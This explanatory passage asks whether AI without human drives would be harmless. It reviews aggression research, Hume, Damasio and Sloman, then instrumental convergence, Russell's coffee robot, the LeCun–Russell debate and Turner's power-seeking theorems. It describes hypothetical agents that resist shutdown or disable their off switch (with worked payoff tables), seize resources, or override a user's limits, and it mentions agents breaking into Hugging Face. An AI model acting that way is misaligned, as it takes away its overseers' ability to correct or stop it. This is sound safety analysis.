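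The primatologist Richard Wrangham has built a theory of human evolution on this distinction. *Honor in the Wild* summarises his theory that people became tamer and gained more self-control over many generations, so they lashed out less. On this account, the same self-control also allowed them to plan, which made them better at deliberate killing. Members of a group could now agree in secret to drive out a bully or kill him, where their ancestors might only have fought him one at a time.

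If Wrangham is right, a machine that never loses its temper lacks the kind of aggression that good planning makes less likely, but its skill at planning would help it with the other kind, planned aggression. Whether it would ever have a reason to plan harm depends on its goals.

Testosterone may also be linked mainly to angry aggression. Geniole and colleagues mention an experiment that varied whether the task provoked the participants. Short-term changes in testosterone correlated with aggression at 0.16 when it did and at only 0.04 when it did not. A single experiment with such small correlations is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the idea that removing the hormone would reduce angry aggression, such as ramming another car in a rage, more than aggression for gain, such as mugging someone for a phone.

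Some psychologists think the distinction is too neat. *Maladaptive Aggression* describes the two kinds as partly overlapping, though with different physiology and brain circuits, and cites Brad Bushman and Craig Anderson's objection that real acts are often more complicated. A man may coldly plan for months to hurt somebody who humiliated him. Agha Mohammad may have blinded the men of Kerman out of fury at their resistance, to warn other cities, or both. The same person can also commit both kinds of violence, so *Neuropsychological assessment of aggressive offenders* describes a move towards treating the two kinds as dimensions on which an act can score high or low.

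This criticism makes it harder to sort violent people into two types, but the comforting argument depends on a much stronger claim, that planned violence always involves some anger. The researchers who prefer dimensions to types do not claim that, and the mugger is an ordinary counterexample.

### Small children hit, bite and kick

About 25 years ago, the American Surgeon General and the World Health Organization concluded that most violent adolescents first became violent in adolescence, when testosterone rises. The Canadian psychologist Richard Tremblay argued that researchers should start much earlier. *Modeling trajectories of physical aggression from infancy to pre-school age* quotes his call to study how each child's aggression develops from infancy and how it relates to later behavior.

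Tremblay and his colleagues have since followed large groups of children. *Risk Factors Associated With Boys’ and Girls’ Developmental Trajectories of Physical Aggression* (Teymoori, Côté and colleagues, 2018), on which Tremblay was senior author, used a representative sample of 2,223 infants born in Quebec in 1997 and 1998. Mothers rated their children seven times between the ages of one and a half and eight, teachers rated them between six and thirteen, and the children rated themselves from the age of ten. Every rater judged how often the child got into fights, physically attacked others, or hit, bit and kicked other children. Total scores could range from 0 to 6.

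Mothers' ratings of aggression averaged 0.69 at eighteen months and doubled to 1.37 at three and a half, the highest average at any age. They fell to 0.92 by age eight, and teachers' ratings averaged 0.18 by thirteen. Part of the later drop may reflect the change of raters, since teachers see less of a child than mothers do. But the mothers' ratings alone show a decline after three and a half.

Boys scored higher than girls at every age, but both peaked at three and a half. Boys have very little testosterone at that age, and when it begins to rise again at puberty, most children are fighting less than they did at nursery school. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that testosterone is what makes people hit each other. It doesn't count against the other half of premise 1, because a toddler's temper may well come from evolved brain circuits.

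Individual children differed widely from the average. Teymoori and colleagues sorted the boys into five groups by how their aggression developed. About a quarter were hardly ever aggressive at any age, while 6 per cent remained highly aggressive into adolescence, as rated by their teachers and themselves. That figure fell to about 3 per cent when the researchers included boys with many missing ratings. The later figures are less certain than the early ones because more than a third of the children had dropped out of the self-ratings at twelve and thirteen, and these children came from poorer families on average.

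*The Role of Inhibitory Control, Attention and Vocabulary in Physical Aggression Trajectories* (van Adrichem, Huijbregts and colleagues, 2020) used mothers' reports of aggression in 182 Dutch children at 12, 20 and 30 months. Some children were already more aggressive than others at 12 months, and some of the more aggressive children stayed that way.

These studies count how often children attack each other but don't measure the damage. A three-year-old who wants a toy truck may bite the child holding it, usually leaving only tears and a tooth mark. A man who bit people whenever they had something he wanted would soon be in prison. Many small children are aggressive, but they do little harm because they are weak.

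### An infant and a newly trained model

An infant has strong drives from its first day. It cries when it is hungry, cold or alone, and keeps crying until someone responds. A newly trained language model has no body to keep warm or fed, and it does no computation between requests. The comforting argument is wrong that infants lack drives, but right that the model lacks the ones infants have. Unlike a newborn, however, the model has been trained on text, and it may have picked up something like human motives from it.

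A modern language model has far more knowledge to draw on than an infant or even a bright adult. Turing wanted his child machine to start out nearly blank and learn from a teacher, but a modern model has been trained on more text than a person could read in a thousand lifetimes before anyone asks it a question. That text includes chemistry textbooks, computer code and accounts of how Wei Zhongxian ran his secret police.

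A new model may lack an infant's motives, but it can be far more capable. A baby cannot carry out a two-step plan, while a language model working as an agent can write programs and use other people's computers. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did something that no child, and very few adults, could have done.

The comparison with infants works best for dependence. An infant would die within days if nobody looked after it, and a model needs people to keep its data centre running. People also raise the infant and train the model.

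But a child becomes independent gradually, and its parents have years to notice the child getting stronger. A model's abilities can jump from one version to the next, and its developers can run thousands of copies of the new version on the day they finish training it. People can also come to depend on the model, as Butler expected, in a way that parents don't depend on a baby. A company that has handed its accounts and customer service to a model may find it very hard to switch the model off.

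## Can a mind be capable and want nothing?

The comparison with eunuchs assumes that a mind could lose its drives and keep its abilities. Eunuchs don't provide a test of that assumption, because they keep most of their drives. If a mind could lose every drive and still think well, Baumeister might be right that a clever machine would want nothing. Otherwise, any machine clever enough to worry about would want something, and its safety would depend on what it wanted.

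### Hume on what moves people to act

The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reasoning alone never moves anyone to act. He wrote, "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions." You can work out by reasoning that a mushroom is poisonous, but whether you throw it away or use it to poison someone depends on what you want.

This agrees with Pinker's view that being smart is different from wanting something. It also implies that a mind with only reason would never do anything, not even choose to think about one question instead of another.

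Hume used "passion" more broadly than people do now. He included calm desires, such as kindness to children, which people mistake for reason because they stir so little emotion. So a stable preference for some outcomes over others would give a machine what Hume thought action requires, even if the machine had nothing like a racing heart.

Immanuel Kant and his followers, unlike Hume, hold that reason alone can move a person to act, for example to keep a promise she would rather break. If they are right, a machine without drives might reason its way to goals of its own, so their view does not support the idea that such a machine would want nothing.

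### Patients who reason well and decide badly

In *Descartes' Error*, the neurologist Antonio Damasio (1994) describes patients who led him to give up a belief he had learned early in life, that sound decisions come from a cool head. One of them, whom he calls Elliot, was a successful businessman until a brain tumour and the operation to remove it damaged his frontal lobes. Elliot still did well on intelligence tests, but he persisted with trivial tasks while neglecting important ones, and he could not choose between equally good options. His marriage ended, and he was left poor and without a steady job.

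Another patient with similar damage once drove to Damasio's laboratory on icy roads. When a driver ahead panicked and skidded, the patient stayed calm and drove on safely. The next day Damasio offered him two dates for his next appointment. He spent almost half an hour listing reasons for and against each, until Damasio told him to come on the second date.

In 1994 Antoine Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues published a card game that measures this kind of trouble. Players start with 2,000 dollars of play money and turn over 100 cards from any of four decks. Every card wins 100 dollars in two of the decks and 50 dollars in the other two, but some cards also carry a penalty. Players lose 250 dollars overall on ten cards from a 100-dollar deck, because its penalties are much larger, and gain 250 dollars on ten cards from a 50-dollar deck.

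Healthy players usually moved to the modest decks, but patients with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes kept returning to the generous ones. In later experiments, healthy players began to sweat slightly before reaching for a bad deck, sometimes before they could explain what was wrong with it. The patients showed no such reaction. Damasio concluded that learned bodily reactions, which he calls somatic markers, steer people away from bad options. Metanexus' *Review of Antonio Damasio’s “Descartes Error”* quotes his view that aspects of emotion are "indispensable for rationality".

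The best-known criticism of the gambling task came from Tiago Maia and James McClelland in 2004. They questioned healthy players in more detail during the game and found that those who chose well could usually say which decks were better. These players may have known what to do without needing bodily signals to guide them.

In 2005, Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah offered another explanation for the patients' losses. In the original game, the generous decks pay out for several cards before the first penalty, so players have to learn that these decks are good and then unlearn it. When Fellows and Farah moved the penalties nearer the start, the patients chose about as well as healthy people. Difficulty in unlearning explains that result better than a missing emotional warning does.

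The philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman (2009), in *Damasio's Error*, objects to Damasio's inference that intelligence needs emotion. Damasio bases it on the finding that damage to the frontal lobes impairs both emotion and intelligent behaviour. But damage to a car's battery silences the horn and also prevents the car from starting, even though a car doesn't need a horn to start. Emotion and intelligence might likewise depend on the same part of the brain without depending on each other.

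Sloman also thinks it obvious that people can settle conflicts between their motives without emotion, using preferences or principles they have learnt. He admits that one could call every preference an emotion, but says this would make Damasio's conclusion trivial. His account still relies on preferences, so it is compatible with Hume's.

Damasio's patients still wanted things, and Elliot became more impulsive after his operation. The people who come closest to wanting nothing have a different injury. In the 1980s the French neurologist Dominique Laplane and his colleagues described patients with damage to the basal ganglia, clusters of cells deep in the brain. Some would sit for hours doing nothing, without getting bored, and said their minds were empty. Several scored normally on intelligence tests and could do things when asked.

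Such a patient is capable and wants very little, but he hardly uses his abilities until someone else gives him a reason to.

### Many motives and too little time

Sloman had argued that capable robots would have emotions long before he criticised Damasio. *Why robots will have emotions* (Sloman and Croucher, 1981) treats emotions as processes that arise when motives, beliefs and perceptions interact. For instance, if someone learns that something she badly wants has become impossible, the news disturbs whatever else she was thinking about.

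Sloman (1990), in *Emotions*, summarises the argument and credits its main idea to Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI. An intelligent agent has many changing motives and lives in a world it cannot fully predict. Its resources are limited, so it cannot reconsider everything each time something happens. It therefore needs a mechanism that notices urgent events and interrupts its current thinking. Sloman argues that such a mechanism will also be able to produce emotional states as a side effect.

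*A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing* (Beaudoin and Sloman, 1991) outlined a plan for an agent with some of these features, and Luc Beaudoin later developed the example of a robot nursemaid in charge of many babies. Suppose the robot is deciding which baby to feed next when another one crawls towards a ditch. It has no time to weigh this against all its other duties, so a quick, rough check marks the new problem as urgent and lets it interrupt. If the robot then cannot reach the baby, the problem may keep interrupting its work, as frantic worry would interrupt a person's, and make it feed the others badly.

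Sloman does not claim that the robot would necessarily feel worried. He writes that feeling an emotion would require further mechanisms for self-monitoring, and that feeling nausea would require a body like ours or a simulation of one. But he thinks an almost bodiless intelligence could look forward excitedly to making a mathematical discovery and be disappointed when it failed.

The argument is plausible for a robot with many jobs and weaker for a program with only one. It also doesn't settle which motives a machine would have. The nursemaid needs alarms about babies and perhaps about its own battery, but it doesn't need to care about its rank among nursemaids. The argument is consistent with AI lacking anger and ambition, but anyone who expects AI to have nothing like emotion must explain how a busy machine would deal with emergencies.

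### A neocortex without the older brain

The American engineer and neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins thinks designers can leave out human drives by copying only part of the brain. In his book *A Thousand Brains* (2021), he distinguishes the neocortex, the brain's large, folded outer sheet, from the older parts beneath it. The neocortex reasons, and the older parts supply the basic drives. The South China Morning Post's *In A Thousand Brains, Jeff Hawkins presents his theory of intelligence* describes the struggle between the two as an underlying theme of the book.

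Hawkins wants to build machines that work like the neocortex. He says the neocortex learns a model of the world, which he compares to a map that can show a traveller the way but has no wish to go anywhere. In his example, a hungry person's old brain signals a need for food. The neocortex finds two places that have had food before, one along a river and the other across a field where tigers live, and reports both without preferring either. The old brain reacts to the tigers and rejects the field.

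In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 3. Two subsystems*, the physicist turned AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) divides the brain in a similar way. He thinks more than 90 per cent of it, including the neocortex, learns from scratch during a person's life. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely innate and steers the learning with signals such as reward. In an example he admits is oversimplified, a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and a human's rewards gaining status, so similar learning machinery produces very different behaviour. Similarly, the same learning program can master either chess or Go, depending on which game it is rewarded for winning.

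Byrnes agrees with Hawkins that a neocortex alone would have no goals, but answers, "A cortex by itself was never the plan." A machine that does useful work needs something in place of the old brain, and its safety depends on what the designers put there. Hawkins partly concedes this when he says that nobody would want to send construction robots to Mars and find them lying in the sun all day.

Byrnes also finds a contradiction in the book. Hawkins writes that the neocortex has no goals or values, but he identifies "us" with the neocortex and fears that the old brain will ruin the better future we imagine. A neocortex without values would not prefer that future to any other.

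Many neuroscientists reject a neat split between an old brain and a new one, and Byrnes himself calls the best-known version of it "rubbish". But his reply to Hawkins relies only on Hume's point that knowing how to do something is different from wanting to do it, so it does not depend on the anatomy.

Byrnes suspects that a mind also needs some drives to become capable. Learning programs used to get stuck in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where points are rare, and researchers made progress by rewarding the programs for finding something new. Byrnes expects machines that learn from scratch to need this kind of curiosity early on. Designers might turn it off later, once the machine has learned that looking for information helps with its tasks.

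Language models are a partial exception. They learn mostly from human writing, so human curiosity has done much of the exploring for them.

### Where a machine without hormones gets its goals

A language model that works as an agent gets its direction from a reward signal during training, the habits that training leaves behind, and the instructions people give it when they use it.

A reward is just a number. Suppose developers are training an agent to book travel, and it checks the traveller's calendar half the time. A scoring program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the booking fits the calendar and 0 if not. One simple training method represents the agent's tendency to check as a number *z*, which sets the probability of checking, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). Each time the agent checks, the method adds *step size* × *reward* × (1 − *p*) to *z*.

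With a step size of 1, the first rewarded check raises *z* from 0 to 0.5 and the probability of checking from 50 to 62 per cent. The second raises the probability to 71 per cent. Developers of real systems adjust billions of numbers in far smaller steps. As with Turing's child machine, the agent's behaviour can change without the agent feeling anything.

The reward usually stops when training ends. Heylighen points out that a model's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how it responds, are then frozen. The learned habit remains, much as people go on saying "please" years after their parents stopped praising them for it. That habit depends on what the scoring program rewarded. If it rewarded only confirmation numbers, the agent may have learned to get a confirmation even when the flight clashes with a meeting.

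An agent can act from habit without having a goal. Suppose an agent usually checks a traveller's calendar before booking a trip, but the calendar is missing. An agent that checks it only by rote will book the trip anyway, while one that is aiming for a booking that fits will ask the traveller which days she is free.

Suppose the traveller asks the trained agent to get her to Lisbon by noon on Tuesday for less than 300 euros. Her employer has also told it to always buy refundable fares.

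| What the agent aims at or tends to do | Where this comes from |
|---|---|
| Get her to Lisbon by noon on Tuesday for under 300 euros | The traveller's request |
| Buy only a refundable fare | The employer's standing instruction |
| Check her calendar and keep trying if a website fails | Habits left by training |
| Obtain her passport number and log in to the airline's website | The agent's own planning |

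The reward signal is not in the table because it acted earlier, when it shaped the habits. Nobody told the agent to obtain a passport number, but it needs one to make the booking, so getting the number is an instrumental goal. Many other tasks would also require passwords and personal details, and this overlap is the basic idea behind instrumental convergence.

These sources of direction can conflict. If the cheapest refundable fare costs 320 euros, the agent should stop and ask, but a strong habit of finishing tasks may lead it to buy the ticket anyway. Such a habit is quite like a drive, because it pushes the agent towards the same kind of outcome whoever gives the instructions.

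### The dilemma about goalless minds

In *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, the evolutionary psychologist John Tooby (2015) compares AI systems to Buddhas, brilliant teachers who contemplate without desire. Animals, by contrast, have motives and can act on them, and Tooby thinks it would be insane to make AI like that.

Tooby gave three reasons why the AI of 2015 was different. Its motives were trivial at most, they weren't connected to a comprehensive picture of the world, and it could do only a few things, such as run a refinery or switch a furnace on and off. Today's language-model agents have a broad picture of the world and can do many things with a computer, so only the reason about trivial motives might still apply to them.

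The argument that AI is safe because it wants nothing does not apply to agents, which developers build to pursue goals such as booking a flight. A system with no goals has no reason to harm anyone, but it will not do an agent's work. Once a system has goals, harming someone could serve one of them. For example, if a flight to Lisbon were full, an AI travel agent with access to the airline's computers could get its user a seat by cancelling a stranger's booking.

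Most bookings don't require that, and an agent might have a goal of treating strangers fairly that outweighs its goal of finding a seat. The dilemma therefore does not prove that agents are dangerous. Whether an agent is dangerous depends on its goals and what it has access to.

### Systems that only answer questions or do short tasks

A system that only answers questions cannot cancel anyone's booking. It may tend to give answers that people like, but it can do harm only through a person who acts on what it writes. Tooby expects the danger to come from people who use technology to win conflicts, and a question-answering system could help them. Still, a person can check an answer before acting on it, which makes such a system safer than an agent with the same abilities.

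That protection comes from how people use the system, which they can easily change. A programmer can write a short loop that asks the model for the next step, carries it out, reports the result and asks again. The same model then works as an agent, much as Laplane's patients could work when somebody prompted them.

Even answering a question can require a goal. Developers train models on hard mathematical problems by rewarding correct final answers, and the models learn which lines of reasoning to follow and when to give one up. These choices are directed at a result, even though the model makes them before the user sees an answer.

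Short, bounded tasks also limit harm. An agent with ten minutes to book one flight has little use for a plan that would produce results next year. When it has finished, its operator can revoke its passwords.

But the instructions have to set clear limits. Even for a task that sounds small, like "Make sure I get to Lisbon", an agent could always make success a little more certain by booking a second seat in case the first airline cancels, and then a third. "Spend ten minutes and no more than 300 euros, and tell me if you can't find anything" leaves much less room for this.

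A short task can still go badly wrong, since an agent can delete a company's records in seconds. Companies also have a reason to make tasks longer, because an assistant that needs new instructions every ten minutes saves little time.

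## Can a goal lead to harm without any aggression behind it?

Harm does not require aggression. A program could cancel a stranger's flight to free a seat for its user without bearing the stranger any ill will. People often do harm in this way, as when a company floods a valley to make a reservoir without disliking anyone who lives there. There is disagreement about whether a capable machine with an ordinary goal would tend to do such harm, and how far it would go.

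### A chess robot that needs money

Omohundro (2008) opens *The Basic AI Drives* with a harmless-sounding chess robot. The robot can't play while it is switched off, so the goal of playing good chess gives it a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if nobody gave it a survival instinct. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reports that his nine-year-old nephew follows this reasoning easily, while people at his early lectures stood up red in the face and screamed.

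Similar reasoning applies to money and computing power. The robot needs computers to run on. It would also benefit from money to buy chess books and hire tutors, according to *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), a page on Omohundro's website. It might scatter copies of itself so that losing one mattered less. It would also have a reason to protect its goal, since it would play less chess if somebody reprogrammed it to play draughts.

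Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", a word the philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks is misleading. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom points out that people don't normally speak of a human drive to file tax returns, even though filing them avoids trouble that would interfere with almost everything else people want.

Bostrom called the general claim the instrumental convergence thesis. Some things would improve an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

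He also describes exceptions. An agent might change its own goals so that others could trust it to keep a bargain. An agent that can ask a reliable expert may have little need to learn more itself. An agent that competes with equally powerful agents may lose more than it gains by seeking extra resources.

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post on a Utrecht University blog, objects that a chess program's goal means nothing outside the moves it searches. This is true of ordinary chess programs, which represent only the board and so cannot protect a power supply. Omohundro's argument applies only to systems that can predict what would happen if someone switched them off. Language models, unlike chess programs, learn from a great deal of writing about computers and off switches.

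### Why Pinker and Bostrom draw opposite conclusions

Pinker's claim that being smart is different from wanting something is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He allows a few exceptions. For example, a very simple mind could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

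The thesis fits Hume's view of motivation but does not depend on it. Even if there are moral truths, and anyone who fully understood them would act on them, a machine could be superb at planning but lack the ability to understand them. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man indifferent to any pain he will suffer on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache next Wednesday. He may be irrational, but he could still be very good at planning.

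Pinker and Bostrom both warn against reading human motives into machines. Bostrom quotes a 2008 example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Covers of old science-fiction magazines sometimes showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist seems to have assumed that a giant insect would find her attractive, without considering what attracts insects. Bostrom adds that an AI could be even less like us than an alien, which would at least have evolved and so would probably care about food, injury and its young.

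A machine might have a reason to seize power even if it had no wish to rule, though Pinker finds the absence of that wish reassuring. Bostrom imagines a machine whose goal is to calculate the digits of pi. With more computers, it could calculate more digits. If it expected to get further by destroying humanity than by cooperating, he writes, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". Yudkowsky had made a similar point in 2008, writing that the AI would neither hate people nor love them, but that they are made of atoms it could use for something else.

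Pinker's conclusion follows only if wanting power for its own sake is the main reason anyone seeks it. Bostrom's requires a machine that has few goals besides its task and is powerful enough that no one can stop it. Yudkowsky's warning against assuming that machines think like people applies to both sides. Expecting a machine to crave rank may be such an assumption, but so may expecting it to pity its victims or decide that it has computed enough digits.

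### A robot that fetches coffee

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. According to an article in Scientific American, such a robot would have a reason to preserve itself, because a dead robot cannot fetch coffee. That reason would be neither innate nor put there by people.

Russell also describes the robot's situation as a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards. The robot gets a reward only for fetching the coffee. A person may switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. However small the risk of being switched off, the robot's best course is to press the button.

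This result depends on the model leaving out any penalty for pressing the button and any value for the person's life. A milder version, in which the robot can only disable its own off switch, shows how much these numbers matter.

Suppose a robot's task is worth 1 if finished and 0 if not. If the robot leaves its off switch alone, there is a 10 per cent chance that someone turns the robot off before it finishes, so the expected value is 0.90. Disabling the switch removes that chance but takes time and effort, which makes the robot fail 2 per cent of the time. The expected value is then 0.98, so a robot designed only to maximise this value disables the switch.

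Designers could penalize the system for disabling the switch. If *p* is the chance of shutdown and *c* is what the system otherwise loses by disabling the switch, the penalty has to be larger than *p* − *c*, which here is 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08.

| Chance of shutdown | Penalty for disabling the switch | Value of leaving it alone | Value of disabling it | Better choice for the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
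| 10% | None | 0.90 | 0.98 | Disable it |
| 1% | None | 0.99 | 0.98 | Leave it alone |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.93 | Disable it |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.88 | Leave it alone |

The robot has no anger, fear or ambition in any row of the table. Its choice depends entirely on the numbers, and a small penalty is enough to make it behave well.

But the right penalty depends on the job. Suppose the robot makes one coffee every morning for a year, and each morning there is a 10 per cent chance that someone switches it off for good before it makes the coffee. On average it will make 9 coffees. If it disables the switch and fails to make coffee on 2 per cent of mornings, it will make about 358, so the penalty would now have to be worth about 349 coffees.

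A penalty for avoiding shutdown would have to cover every way of avoiding it. A robot that loses points only for cutting the wire to its switch might still keep its owner away from the switch by locking the kitchen door or persuading them to go out for the day.

### The argument on Facebook

In 2019 LeCun posted on Facebook an article about the Terminator that he and Zador had written. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the discussion that followed with other researchers. Russell gave the example of his coffee robot and stressed that it had "no built-in emotions, no built-in survival instinct". Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, asked LeCun to respond.

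LeCun's first reply was that the robot's reason to protect itself disappears once it has delivered the coffee. That is right if the robot treats the job as finished. Bostrom discusses a machine that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep recounting them and gather more equipment for further checks, because each check makes success slightly more certain. The machine needs a rule for when to stop, as does the travel agent that books a second and third seat to Lisbon.

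LeCun also wrote that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, which he compared to building a car without brakes. Russell answered that people give machines the wrong goals all the time. When LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, Russell said this proved his point, because Facebook had put the wrong goal into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun saw nothing remarkable in this, since the company had noticed the bad effects and corrected them.

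The Facebook example supports both men. Competent engineers did choose a bad goal, and they were able to replace it. But Facebook's software could not resist the change. Bostrom argued that a capable agent would have a reason to resist, because it would achieve less of its present goal if someone gave it a new one. LeCun expected machines to be easier to control than people because engineers can alter their goals directly. Bengio thought that a system cleverer than people might stop them from doing so.

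LeCun suggested building equally powerful AI systems to set the goals of the others. Bengio replied, based on experience with present methods, that programs that learn to judge other programs tend to be biased, and that training a program against a fixed judge does not work well.

Zador raised a different objection to the example. He argued that killing people would be a bad plan for a robot that was not all-powerful, because they would fight back, and that an all-powerful robot could just put a force field round its switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to prevent. Zador is right that the threat of retaliation can restrain a machine. If the threat raised the penalty for disabling the switch from 2 to 15 per cent, the robot in the worked example would leave the switch alone, since 0.85 is less than 0.90. This protection would fail if the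 robot became strong enough to ignore the threat.

Russell proposed that we stop building machines that pursue a fixed goal as if it were certainly the right one. A robot that was unsure what people wanted could treat an attempt to switch it off as evidence that it was making a mistake. Suppose its owner reaches for the switch in 10 per cent of cases, and only when finishing the task would have a value of −1. Leaving the switch alone is still worth 0.90, but disabling it is now worth only 0.98 × (0.90 − 0.10), or about 0.78. The robot therefore has a reason to accept shutdown even without a penalty for resisting, provided it trusts the owner's judgement.

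Bengio thought the main disagreement was over whether people could make the goals they give machines match what they really want. He suspected that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of success, while Russell would not. LeCun listed points on which he and Russell perhaps agreed, including that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives.

By then LeCun was relying mainly on good engineering rather than the absence of human drives. He said he understood the coffee argument but thought it relevant only in a world where brilliant designers gave their machines moronic goals.

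He also pointed out that essentially no AI system in 2019 was autonomous. Once trained, each system carried out its task without reference to the goal. That reply is much weaker now that agents plan their own steps.

### Does only evolution make creatures seek power?

In the same discussion, LeCun argued that instrumental goals influence behaviour much less than hardwired ones. Otherwise, he asked, why don't solitary animals such as orangutans try to dominate others?

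An orangutan might gain little from ruling other orangutans, or it might be unable to work out how to gain from it. Bostrom expects more intelligent agents to recognise instrumental reasons more often, so an animal that plans only a little way ahead is a poor test of what a good planner would do.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues more generally that power-seeking doesn't need an evolutionary history. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) quotes him as saying that "power is extremely useful to accomplishing objectives—indeed, it is so almost by definition". Natural selection may have led people to enjoy power because it was useful, and it would be useful to a machine too. An airline likewise stores fuel because it has flights to operate, without the history of hunger that led camels to store fat.

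Carlsmith limits his claim to agents that already pursue objectives their makers did not intend, and says their incentive to seek power holds other things being equal. An agent that seeks power only because it is useful has a reason to stop when more power would not help, which a person who loves power may not have. So the lack of evolved drives would offer some protection, though not much if the goal were so open-ended that more power always helped a little.

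### How many goals favour staying switched on?

Russell's robot has a goal that favours resisting shutdown, but other goals might not. In *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, the AI researcher Alexander Turner (TurnTrout) complains that nobody in the 2019 discussion noticed they should have been debating how likely it is that seeking power is an agent's best option, given a fixed environment and some beliefs about what the agent's goal might be.

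A simple model shows how likely an agent's goal is to favor avoiding shutdown. Suppose the agent will finish in one end state if it is shut down, or in one of *n* others if it keeps running. An observer who knows nothing about its goal draws a value for each end state independently from the same continuous distribution, which makes a tie practically impossible. Each of the *n* + 1 end states is then equally likely to have the highest value, so shutdown is best with probability 1/(*n* + 1) and staying on is best with probability *n*/(*n* + 1).

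With one alternative to shutdown, there is a 50 per cent chance that staying on is best. With three alternatives the chance is 75 per cent, and with 99 it is 99 per cent. The agent does not dislike shutdown in this model, since the observer draws shutdown's value in the same way as the value of every other option. Staying on is usually best because it offers many options, while shutdown is only one.

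In 2021 Turner and his colleagues proved theorems that extend this idea to agents that make a series of choices. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) sets out a simplified version. Turner's group took any set of values and counted the results of every way of assigning them to the states, so they did not have to assume that all the values came from one distribution. With four end states and four different values, there are 24 arrangements. The highest value falls on shutdown in 6 of them, and the other 18, again 75 per cent, favour staying on.

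Turner's group defined the power of a state *s* as follows:

Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*\* is the largest total reward that an agent starting in *s* can collect, with later rewards counting for less. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much less. *R*(*s*) is the reward for the state the agent is already in, which the formula subtracts because power concerns the future. E means the average over the goals the agent might have, and the fraction at the front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

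Suppose the reward for each state is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. A shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 0.5, because the agent can only get that state's reward, which averages 0.5. If the agent can instead move freely among three states, it can go to the best one and stay there, and its power is 0.75.

According to one theorem, a state with more options has at least as much power as a state with fewer, for most ways of shuffling the values. According to another, when an agent chooses between two regions, going to the one with more options is optimal at least as often across the shuffles. Since an agent can do nothing more after shutdown, choosing shutdown is usually not optimal.

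These results depend on several assumptions:

- The world has a finite number of states, and rewards depend only on which state the agent is in.
- The agent adds up its rewards over time, discounts later ones and always acts optimally.
- The larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one, so that swapping the names of some states would turn the smaller set into part of the larger.
- For the theorem about choices, the agent cannot reach either region by taking some other action.

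"Most" here means most possible goals, not most of the goals that developers are likely to produce. Turner's group also conjectured, but did not prove, that agents that care enough about the distant future would tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad argues that people conflate three claims of very different strength. The first is that power would help agents achieve many goals. A stronger claim is that agents will pursue power. A much stronger one is that they will pursue it so far that, if they succeed, humanity will permanently lose control of its future. Carlsmith's argument that AI could cause an existential catastrophe needs the third claim, and Thorstad thinks neither the leading informal argument nor Turner's theorems establish it.

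Thorstad gives the example of money, which would help him achieve many of his goals. He would not rob a bank to get it, even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. An AI agent might likewise have several goals, some of which would limit how it pursued the others.

As with the penalty in the worked example, a machine with enough concern for people would leave its switch alone. Thorstad is right that nobody can rule out such a machine by reasoning about goals in general. But he refrains from robbing banks because of values he already has, and leaving out human drives would not give a machine those values.

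He has two good objections to counting goals. One uses an imaginary place called Dreamland, which an agent can enter but never leave, and where it counts sheep while moving among a great many harmless states. In an example with three ordinary end states, Dreamland replaces shutdown with 100 states. If values are assigned to all these states at random, staying in the ordinary world is best only about 3 per cent of the time. Counting goals therefore leads to the implausible conclusion that designers could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland.

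Thorstad rightly doesn't believe that. A sensible agent would treat all the dream states as roughly one option because they are much the same. But if so, we can learn little from counting states unless we know which differences the agent cares about.

A better defence of instrumental convergence starts from the tasks that people actually give to machines, such as making coffee, booking plane tickets and writing software, rather than assuming random goals. A machine can't complete these tasks if it is switched off or doing something else. It therefore has a reason to keep running, though the reason may be weak and other goals may outweigh it.

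Thorstad also objects that shuffling an agent's values shows what it would do with different values, which it may never have been likely to have. He values helping an old lady across the street and is strongly opposed to robbing her. There are many more ways to harm her than to help her, so most reshufflings of his values would favour some crime, but this does not mean he only narrowly avoided becoming a criminal. Similarly, a well-trained AI might have had little chance of acquiring values that favour resisting shutdown.

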